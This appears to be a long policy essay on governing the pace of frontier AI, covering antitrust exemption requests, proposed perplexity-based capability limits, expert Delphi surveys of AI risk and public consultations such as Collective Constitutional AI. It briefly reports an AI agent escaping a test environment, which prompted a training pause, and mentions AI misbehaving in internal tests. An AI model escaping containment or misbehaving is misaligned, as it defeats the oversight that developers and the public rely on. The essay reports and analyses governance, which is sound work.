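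AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning a way for the leading companies to keep challengers out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse" and suggested a different way to structure safety talks.

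The two requests that Ferguson found suspicious are consistent if a company fears falling behind its competitors by slowing down alone. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models that September after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". But the critics are right that a broad exemption would cover far more than a safety pause. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law is already enough to distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion, or whether companies need clearer guidance from the authorities. If Congress set the limits, the companies would not need to agree on them among themselves, and most of the problem would disappear.

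The White House preferred another voluntary agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the White House meeting, and officials were considering whether to make the terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026) was more critical, summing up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." External audits would fill a gap that both scoring studies encountered, provided that the auditors can publish what they find.

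### The proposal for agreed limits on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure each company's progress. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on his proposal in a statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted AI labs to agree on limits to how capable "superintelligence" may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

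The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. If the probability is one in four, its perplexity is 4, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

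Perplexity has some advantages as a measure. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that models have advanced in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as perplexity has improved. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although he admitted that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

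Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at a task. By Lorica's summary of the argument, a limit would encourage labs to get more out of that stage, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the extra time to find better training methods.

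A limit on loss alone would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 the same, because their loss was roughly equal. Yet GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of overall capability and o3 scored 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

A cap might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared models that anyone can download and found that those with the same perplexity became more capable over time at about half the speed of the leading ones (52%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for companies' private models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The actual effect could well be smaller, because companies would put more effort into the methods the cap doesn't restrict. Halving the speed would still be very useful to anyone who wants more time for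 safety research, but it would restrain progress much less than the word "limit" suggests.

### Who would set the limits

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's statement does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. The statement says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, labs would individually adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment on the statement, dismisses the idea as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That goes too far, since a lab that published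 its perplexity and a limit would at least give outsiders a number to check, although no such limit currently exists.

Agreement among the labs will be hard to reach. Earlier in the autumn, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, which predicted that the company would get a "reality check" on the difficulty. But some of the argument is now public. Pachocki and Kaplan exchanged figures and objections within two weeks, whereas outsiders saw only the final text from the talks behind the 2023 commitments.

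Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to go public. A company in that position would gain from any rule that kept competitors in their current order, whatever its motives for proposing one.

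Amodei moved some way towards this view in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the most advanced models. Legislation would give the public a role through its elected representatives, and evaluators with access to a company's systems could examine internal practices that the scoring studies could not cover. Anthropic says it has begun working with such evaluators.

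Both companies say that the public should have a more direct influence. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Amodei wrote that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", which a slower pace would leave more time for. Neither company appears to have proposed a consultation, a citizens' panel or any other way to find out what the public wants. Anthropic has come closest by publishing information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI carries out, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides up its computing power. Anyone can use those figures to argue for a limit, but the companies would not have to respond.

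## Expert surveys and Delphi panels that count agreement

In most of the processes described so far, a drafter listened to other people and decided what they had agreed on, usually without publishing any numbers. In a survey, each expert rates each item separately, and the organisers can publish how many supported it. The organisers still choose the experts and write the questions, and both affect the result.

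### How the Delphi method works

A Delphi study is a survey in rounds. Experts answer separately, see how the group answered and may then revise their own answers. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early application in 1963. A typical study runs like this:

1. The organisers choose the experts and write the questions, usually ratings on a fixed scale.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
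3. The organisers send everyone the distribution of ratings and the reasons, without names.
4. Each expert keeps or changes their rating.
5. The organisers repeat the last two steps for a set number of rounds, or until the ratings settle.
6. They apply a cut-off to decide which items count as consensus.

Members of a Delphi panel don't know who wrote which comment, so a famous professor's opinion has no more weight than a junior researcher's. The rounds also help separate real disagreement from misunderstanding.

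In an invented example, nine experts rate how well independent testing before release would reduce the risk of a cyberattack, from 1 (useless) to 5 (very effective). In the first round, one gives it a 1 and another a 2 because both assume testers would see only what the company chose to show them. After others point out that the question specifies full access, both raise their scores by two points. One expert who gave a 5 reads that early tests miss dangers that emerge slowly, and drops to a 4. Another expert moves from 3 to 4.

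| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in order | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Median (the middle rating) | 4 | 4 |
| Spread of the middle five ratings | 3 to 5 | All 4 |
| Within one point of the median | 7 of 9 (78%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Exactly on the median | 2 of 9 (22%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |

Suppose the cut-off requires at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than half to equal it. The first round fails both tests and the second passes both, although the median is 4 each time. A median or an average should therefore be reported with a measure of spread. If four experts had chosen 1, one had chosen 3 and four had chosen 5, the median and the average would both be 3, the same as if all nine had chosen 3.

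### The 2026 study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind on AI risk. Its core team works at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, did not influence the data or the analysis.

The team emailed experts from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and posted a form for volunteers. It could track responses only for the first two routes, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. To qualify, a person needed two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial publications. The 272 people who qualified came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Of those who named their type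 of employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings and anonymous comments from other participants. AI summarized at least some of the comments, a role similar to a drafter's, but the experts could also read the originals. All three rounds were completed by 214 people (79%), and 58 dropped out.

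The experts rated 24 risks, but each person rated only those they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can explain. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they are, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

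| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, current practices | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

Under current practices, the average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it was at least 10% for five, including environmental harm and inequality, and above 5% for all 24. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures into a high probability of at least one catastrophe, since one catastrophe could involve several of the risks.

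The panel also rated how responsible each group was for dealing with each risk. Developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) scored 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly all of them. Users and the people affected by AI's decisions were the most vulnerable, but the panel gave them moderate responsibility at most.

### Where the 272 disagreed

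The headline percentages are averages, not a consensus. For severity, each expert spread points across several levels. Standard consensus cut-offs do not suit such answers, so Saeri and colleagues applied a cut-off only to the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. The experts differed sharply over how many points to put on catastrophe, so an average may describe hardly anyone's view. On AI that pursues its own goals, for instance, some commenters expected serious harm by 2030, while others thought the risk implausible because current systems have no goals of their own.

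When the experts could pick three top concerns from all 24 risks, even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27%.

The experts agreed about vulnerability mostly at the top of the scale. Where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met the cut-off for agreement, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Better evidence could settle some of those disputes, since who is exposed to what is a factual question. Disputes about responsibility are harder to settle. For example, people's views of blame partly determine whether they think a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers' AI agents do to each other.

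The cut-off for consensus is slightly uncertain. At least 90% of ratings had to be within one point of the median, but the share that had to be exactly on it is over 60% in the paper's methods section and over 50% in a supplement. The nine invented experts above would have reached consensus only under the supplement's cut-off.

The percentages may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and the participants rated the risks they work on. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. On the other hand, the last round closed in November 2025, so the ratings don't reflect any AI capabilities developed since then.

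Saeri and colleagues did not define "pragmatic" mitigations, which is the main gap for anyone drawing up a list of mitigations. They kept the description short on purpose and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The panel expected mitigations to help with every risk, but nobody asked the experts which mitigations would help.

### The 2024 survey of 27 mitigations

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) did ask this in an earlier survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They invited 303 experts, and 76 (25%) completed the survey. Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper came out on 14 November 2024, the same day as the first draft of the European code of practice.

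The experts said how far they agreed that each of 27 mitigations would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, serious threats to public safety such as biological or nuclear weapons, and harmful discrimination. Eight measures stood out, and because agreement varied by risk, the table shows the lowest and highest share of experts who agreed.

| Measure | Agreed it would be effective |
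|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of how a company tests its models | 63–83% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as a chief risk officer | 59–79% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |
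| Filtering what users ask and what models answer | 51–84% |

Almost two thirds of the experts included independent audits before release among the ten measures they thought would work best together. The list that the Institute for Security and Technology agreed on in two closed discussions includes neither these audits nor protection for whistleblowers.

Identity checks on customers, "unlearning" (removing particular dangerous knowledge from a trained model) and sharing safety cases were among the measures with the least support. More experts called these three technically infeasible than any other measure, though only 7% to 9% did so. Partnership on AI's working group, by contrast, had made checks on customers' identity or eligibility a minimum practice for frontier models. The paper gives safety cases the same description as another item, on disclosing how a company makes decisions. If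 the respondents saw that description too, many may have been rating something other than safety cases.

Drafters also influenced this count before it began. Uuk and colleagues started with 37 measures, which 15 people rated before a June 2024 workshop at a conference in California. The five lowest-rated measures included ethics reviews and "dual control", which requires at least two people to approve critical decisions. Uuk and colleagues then merged both with board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audits into one governance item, which ranked among the top eight. The 76 experts who rated this item may have supported all five parts or only some. Two more of the bottom five, labels for AI-generated content and restrictions on deepfakes, did not make the final list, so the larger group never rated them.

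Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. This let the experts judge each measure separately from its execution, but it ruled out many of the ways a safeguard can fail. An expert could agree that audits would reduce a risk under those conditions and still oppose them as too expensive, or doubt that any regulator is competent enough. Uuk and colleagues say that the percentages are not endorsements.

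People from industry made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who replied. They might have known more about whether the measures were practical, though they would also have had a motive to call the costly ones infeasible. The survey had a single round, so nobody could respond to anyone else's reasons.

### Scoring before a closed discussion

Organisers can also count opinions at a meeting. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) describes a workshop held under the Chatham House Rule with 14 experts: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Most of the lead researchers work at RAND or at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models.

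The researchers listed 60 possible projects, partly from interviews with five experts. Participants suggested more, and the researchers removed duplicates, leaving 68. Each participant rated the importance of every project from 1 to 5, then discussed the reasons in small groups.

Unlike an ordinary closed discussion, scoring first prevents a senior official from swaying the others' scores by speaking early, and it gives quiet participants as much weight as talkative ones. It also produces figures that the organisers can publish without revealing who said what. Gekker and colleagues published an average and a measure of disagreement for each of their leading projects. But they describe no second round of scoring, so the figures don't reflect anything the participants learned from each other.

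The way they converted the ratings also affected the ranking. To match the wording of the scoring guide, they changed the ratings from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single 5 counted as much as ten 4s. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first with 46.89 points, and sharing government intelligence about threats with AI labs ranked second with 46.75.

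The published figures are detailed enough to work out the ratings behind these totals. Nine people apparently rated the deterrence strategy, giving it four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. Twelve rated intelligence sharing, giving it five 5s, six 4s and a 3. On the original scale, intelligence sharing has the higher average (4.3 against 4.0) and less disagreement, so the deterrence strategy ranks first because of the conversion.

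For a second ranking, seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing work on it. The researchers then divided importance by effort, and divided the result by the number of existing projects plus one. An online library of AI security resources ranked first, although its importance score was only 8.75, because it would take little effort and few others were working on it.

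The participants decided only the ranking. Individual specialists then wrote the analysis and proposed projects for each priority, drawing on their own knowledge as well as the workshop. Irregular's staff had helped design the interviews and the workshop, and several recommendations, including audits of AI companies and specifications for top-level red teaming, could bring the company more business. Gekker and colleagues disclose this at length, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method favoured Irregular.

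### The Berkeley meetings on intolerable risk

The Seoul commitments left companies to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk. To help, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley held a roundtable on 12 November 2024, published a first draft of their recommendations that month and discussed it at an online workshop on 16 December. Raman, Madkour and colleagues published the resulting paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, in February 2025.

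The paper advises developers and governments to leave a margin of safety when they set a threshold, because risk estimates are so uncertain. It also advises them to compare a model with a suitable baseline, such as what a terrorist could find out without the model. It recommends that they set thresholds through discussion among several sectors, and doesn't draw the red lines itself.

Because the draft was published, outsiders can see what changed. In November, Raman and colleagues had limited intolerable risks to malicious uses of a model's capabilities. In February they added harms that build up across society, such as large-scale discrimination, and a case study on misinformation. They attribute the wider scope to the workshops and to recent policy, including the second draft of the European code. A month later, the chairs of that code removed discrimination from the list of risks that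 companies must assess.

The paper names 32 participants, who "do not necessarily endorse" its recommendations. Its account of the revision omits how many of them wanted the wider scope and whether anyone objected. Collecting a separate score for each category of risk before the discussion would have answered both questions with little extra work. Companies could also have seen which thresholds had broad support and which were mainly the authors' own proposals.

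### Counting documents instead of people

Researchers can also look for agreement by comparing existing lists. Saeri and colleagues did this without a meeting for the MIT FutureTech catalogue, sorting the 831 mitigations from its 13 documents into 23 types. They tried using AI to extract the mitigations, but it missed some, merged others and occasionally invented one, so people had to check everything.

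| Type of mitigation | Documents that include it, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | 13 |
| Testing and auditing | 12 |
| Incident reporting | 11 |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 7 |
| Releasing a model in stages | 5 |
| Aligning models with human values | 5 |
| Preventing conflicts of interest | 3 |

The lists share many broad headings but agree less on what companies should do under them. "Risk management", like "red teaming", covers very different actions, from checking whether a lab's safety framework is adequate to vetting a supplier before buying AI software. In a 2023 survey that Saeri and colleagues cite, 26% of experts answered "I don't know" when asked about "enterprise risk management", more than for any other practice.

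The total of 831 is the sum of the items in each document, so a measure that appears in five documents counts five times.

The documents are also not independent. The 2024 survey is one of the 13, and Uuk and colleagues took many of its 27 measures from three of the others. The same measure may therefore appear in all four only because one drafter read another's list. Measures that appear rarely may still be good. Protecting whistleblowers accounts for 10 of the 831 entries, yet at least 66% of the experts in the 2024 survey thought it would be effective against each risk.

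### Who gets counted

The panels also overlap. Madhulika Srikumar, who led Partnership on AI's deployment guidance, answered the 2024 survey, took part in the Berkeley meetings and is one of the many authors of the Delphi paper, most of whom contributed as panellists. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University also took part in all three. Sella Nevo of RAND answered the 2024 survey and is a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*. They are obvious people to ask, but when several exercises reach similar conclusions, it is partly because they share participants.

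A panel chosen for its expertise also leaves out most of the people whom the Delphi experts considered most vulnerable. Experts can better judge whether a safeguard would work, but they have no special authority on how much risk other people should accept for AI's benefits.

Agreement among experts is a weak substitute for evidence, even on whether a safeguard works. Saeri and colleagues suggest a further Delphi study on how effective and practical particular mitigations are. It would add the rounds of feedback that the 2024 survey lacked, but it would still collect opinions. Uuk and colleagues call for data on what the measures cost and whether the number of incidents changes once companies adopt them. Collecting those data depends on companies reporting their incidents, the measure that the 76 experts rated highest.

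## Asking the general public which safeguards it wants

To hear from people whom expert panels leave out, governments, companies and researchers have sometimes asked the public directly, in three main ways:

- In an open call for written comments, officials may hear arguments they had not considered, but respondents select themselves, so one concern can dominate, as copyright did among individuals' comments on the US AI Action Plan.
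- In a representative survey, organisers choose people who resemble the population in characteristics such as age and income. They can then generalise the percentages to a whole country, but most people answer quickly and can only answer what the organisers thought to ask.
- In a deliberation, ordinary people, often chosen by lot, receive information and discuss the subject before they answer. Their answers are better informed but come from a small group, and the organisers choose the information.

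### What lay people proposed for AI in the news

In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues asked Americans who should do what about ten harms from generative AI in the news media, including misinformation, sensationalism, unemployment and addiction. To make the harms concrete, the researchers first had participants read short stories by GPT-4 about life in the United States five years later.

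In the first survey, 40 people each read three stories and proposed four responses per story, naming an actor and an action for each response. The researchers merged similar answers and removed those that policy could not bring about, such as families talking about the news together. That left 228 pairs of actor and action, including schools promoting healthy use of generative AI. In the second survey, 86 people rated pairs on how much they agreed with them and how much priority they deserved.

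| Who should act | Share of the 228 proposals | Share of the top five proposals for each harm |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 27% | 10% |
| Technology companies | 26% | 22% |
| News publishers | 21% | 36% |
| Schools | 9% | 18% |

The first group named the government most often, but the second group gave higher priority to action by publishers, companies and schools. Fact-checking was the most valued action, followed by education and transparency, which mostly meant labelling AI-generated content or explaining a model's answers. Proposals to "ban" or "limit" something usually ranked near the bottom. Barnett and colleagues suggest that this reflects American politics, where companies largely regulate themselves, and that Europeans might answer differently.

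Some ideas that raters liked were rarely proposed. Only one person suggested that technology companies should need users' consent before training personalisation algorithms on their data, but raters agreed with it strongly, giving it an average of 6.24 out of 7. But the average for all proposals was 5.65, and raters gave nearly half of them high priority. Nobody had to choose between measures or consider what they would cost, so the ratings are more useful for identifying unpopular ideas than for ranking popular ones.

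The researchers then used an AI model to turn the results for each harm into a one-page fact sheet for policymakers. Natali Helberger, a law professor and co-author who has advised European institutions, guided and judged the sheets. The team concluded that the sheets were most useful when arranged by actor, with disputed proposals marked. Some proposals were impractical, such as automating fact-checking. Others were dangerous, such as having governments punish people who share false information, which could lead to censorship. The team therefore recommends the sheets as material for discussion, not as policies to adopt.

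That is a sensible conclusion from a small study. The participants came from an online research platform and were not a representative sample. Only one expert assessed the sheets, and she had helped run the study. No policymaker has tested the sheets.

### A chatbot trained on the public's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, let members of the public write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its models with a "constitution", a list of principles that its own staff had written. During training, an AI model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns from those choices.

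For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but they could not match by race because the survey company did not track it. They accepted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, since participants in earlier trials had submitted confused or off-topic statements. The sample therefore represented only people who already knew something about the subject.

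Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. It falls between a survey and a deliberation, because people respond to each other's ideas but do not discuss them. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. In total they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

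The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant or infeasible, which left 275 statements. Some of the rejected statements proposed safeguards, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with these decisions.

Software then sorted participants by their voting patterns and found two groups. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated probability of agreement in one group by that in the other:

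score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, even though the statement might easily win a simple vote. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed support from at least 72.3% of each group, and more if the other group was not unanimous. Support of 90% and 80% would just miss, at 0.72. The researchers arrived at this cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, rather than by choosing it on principle.

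*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process was a form of majority rule. The scoring was stricter than that, because either group could veto a statement. But this veto protected only minorities large and distinctive enough for the software to identify as a group. Disabled people, for instance, had no veto, and a principle on accessibility passed because most other people supported it too.

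The public's list and Anthropic's overlapped by roughly 50%. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity, accessibility and what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid. It excluded statements on which the groups conflicted, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The list therefore covered points on which Americans already agreed and left the hardest questions open. Huang and colleagues also let the model decide what to do when two principles conflict.

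The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two scored almost equally on tests of knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). The model with the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, including disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful and the company's version slightly more harmless, though the difference in harmlessness was barely significant. The models also answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the company's refused to answer. But Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its rules.

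### What became of the public's rules

According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which accompanied new models in March 2024, the company added one principle from the experiment, about understanding and accommodating people with disabilities. It had published most of the other principles in May 2023.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, thank colleagues and external reviewers and name "several Claude models" among the contributors. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, criticises the company for not mentioning the 2023 experiment, which had shown that public input was feasible and led to different rules. Abiri also describes the 50% overlap as 50% divergence, which overstates the disagreement, because people don't necessarily oppose an idea that is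 missing from their list. But the main criticism is sound, because Anthropic published its rules without giving the public any authority over them.

Anthropic has since consulted more selectively. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One session led to an experiment in which Claude could request a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task, and it misbehaved less in several internal tests. Most consultations produce less concrete results, but the participants were specialists in ethics and religion rather than a cross-section of the public.

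OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of sensitive prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's written rules, the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The differences were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

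The 80% figure may be too high. OpenAI notes that the model doing the ranking had already been trained on human preference data, which may partly explain why it agreed with people. The company also did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

### The consultation before the Paris summit

A larger exercise preceded the AI Action Summit that France hosted in February 2025. The organisers, in partnership with the French presidency, consulted citizens and experts separately. Make.org's *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* reports the results of the citizen consultation, an open online vote that ran from 18 September to 4 November 2024. The 11,661 participants made 649 proposals and cast 121,325 votes, or about ten each.

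The most popular themes were monitoring the expansion of AI and defining its role in society (86% support), harmonising ethics and global governance (85%), and strengthening legal frameworks (81%). These are broad enough that few people would vote against them. Specific proposals divided voters more. On a proposal to ban AI outright, 44% agreed and 38% disagreed, while only 28% supported quickly introducing AI management tools in hospitals to save money.

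Anyone could vote, so the percentages are not representative of a wider population. People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but made up 42% of the comparison population. Those aged 35 to 44, many of whom will work alongside AI for decades, cast 8% of the votes but made up 15% of that population.

The second consultation gathered input from more than 200 experts in universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations, according to The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*. The organisers presented the results of both consultations at the Athens Roundtable on 9 December 2024. In *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, they say that both citizens and experts wanted robust AI governance.

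The consultation probably did not change any decision at the summit. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) promises to advance the public interest and narrow digital divides. These goals match the citizens' wishes, but they are broad enough to match the results of almost any consultation. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* said leading politicians and industry figures were pushing for deregulation, the opposite of what 81% of the votes on legal frameworks had favoured. The organisers do not appear to have traced any commitment by a government or company to one of the 649 proposals.

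### Newer public exercises

A French advisory body, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, has explained more clearly how it used the answers to a later consultation. According to its *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter*, 6,122 people replied to the open online consultation between 10 December 2025 and 12 January 2026, and the council adopted their priorities for its own work programme. The council warns of "community bias" in the results, a common problem when groups can encourage their members to reply. The public influenced what the council would work on, but that decision did not concern what AI companies must do.

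The EPFL AI Center, at a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland, organised a citizens' assembly in November 2025 and published its report in February 2026. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected names, 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland answered a survey, and 40 citizens then met and agreed on 20 proposals for political authorities and the wider community. If all 734 came from that list, only about one in ten people replied. Random selection stops organisers from choosing whom to invite, but uninterested people can still decline. So far, no authority appears to have changed a policy because of the assembly.

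A coalition that started at the Paris summit has a much larger plan. Democracy Without Borders reports that the coalition wanted to involve 10,000 ordinary citizens from over 100 countries in 2025 and 2026, through local dialogues and a global deliberative poll. In such a poll, organisers survey a representative sample, let participants learn about and discuss the subject, and then survey them again. This would combine the main advantages of surveys and deliberation, and measure how much the discussion changed people's minds. The coalition does not appear to have published results yet.

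### What companies do when nobody is watching

The experiments by Anthropic and OpenAI were unusual. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared what official guidance recommends with what developers do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including Partnership on AI, then surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them.

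Twenty-six of the 29 organisations recommended involving outsiders to shift some decision-making power to the people a system affects. Among the developers, 58% involved typical users and 23% outside specialists. Only 4% involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with AI, but only 11% involved them. Developers were no more likely to consult a group if they expected their system to affect it.

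Consultation also often came too late. The most common methods were prototype and usability tests, which took place after managers had decided what the product was for. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or other affected people to decide a system's purpose. One had warned managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that they cared only about bad publicity.

Most participants were men based in Britain, and they worked on many kinds of software, so the figures do not describe frontier AI companies specifically. People interested in consultation were probably more likely to answer the survey, so ordinary practice may be worse. Kallina and colleagues think companies will not change by themselves and propose a legal duty to report, at the start of a project, how affected communities helped to set its aims. Companies already respond to legal pressure, since respondents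 who consulted people to meet legal requirements ranked this among their most important reasons.

### How lay proposals compare with experts' lists

No study has used the same question for the public and experts, so any comparison is rough. The closest match is between the American news study and the two expert surveys (the 2024 survey of 27 mitigations and the 2025 Delphi study).

| | Lay participants | Experts |
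|---|---|---|
| Leading measures | Fact-checking, transparency, education | Incident reporting, risk assessment and audits before release, protection for whistleblowers |
| Technical detail | Mostly general aims, such as more fact-checkers | Named mechanisms, such as outside limits that trigger a halt |
| Who should act | Publishers, technology companies, schools, government | Mainly developers and governance bodies |

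Some of the difference comes from the questions. People who have just read a story about fake news are more likely to think of newspaper editors, and less likely to propose safeguards against biological weapons, than experts who were asked about weapons. The disagreement over labelling AI-generated content is more telling. Lay participants gave labelling high priority, whereas the organisers of the 2024 survey had dropped it after experts rated it poorly. The experts may be right that labels do little against severe risks, but labels would still help someone who wants to know whether a photograph is real.

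Lay participants also spread responsibility more widely. They wanted schools to teach people how to judge AI-generated material and unions to secure fair treatment for workers replaced by AI. Barnett and colleagues point out that regulation such as the EU's AI Act concentrates on the companies that develop or deploy systems. Lay participants and experts agreed on outside checks, though. One lay proposal was that technology companies pay independent organisations to monitor their models' output, similar to the audits experts favoured.

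### Does the public know enough?

Opponents of public input can point to real difficulties. The chatbot experiment had to exclude people unfamiliar with AI, and its organisers still discarded hundreds of statements, though many were duplicates. The news study produced proposals that were unworkable or would threaten free speech. Most people probably don't know whether removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model works, or what an auditor needs to see.

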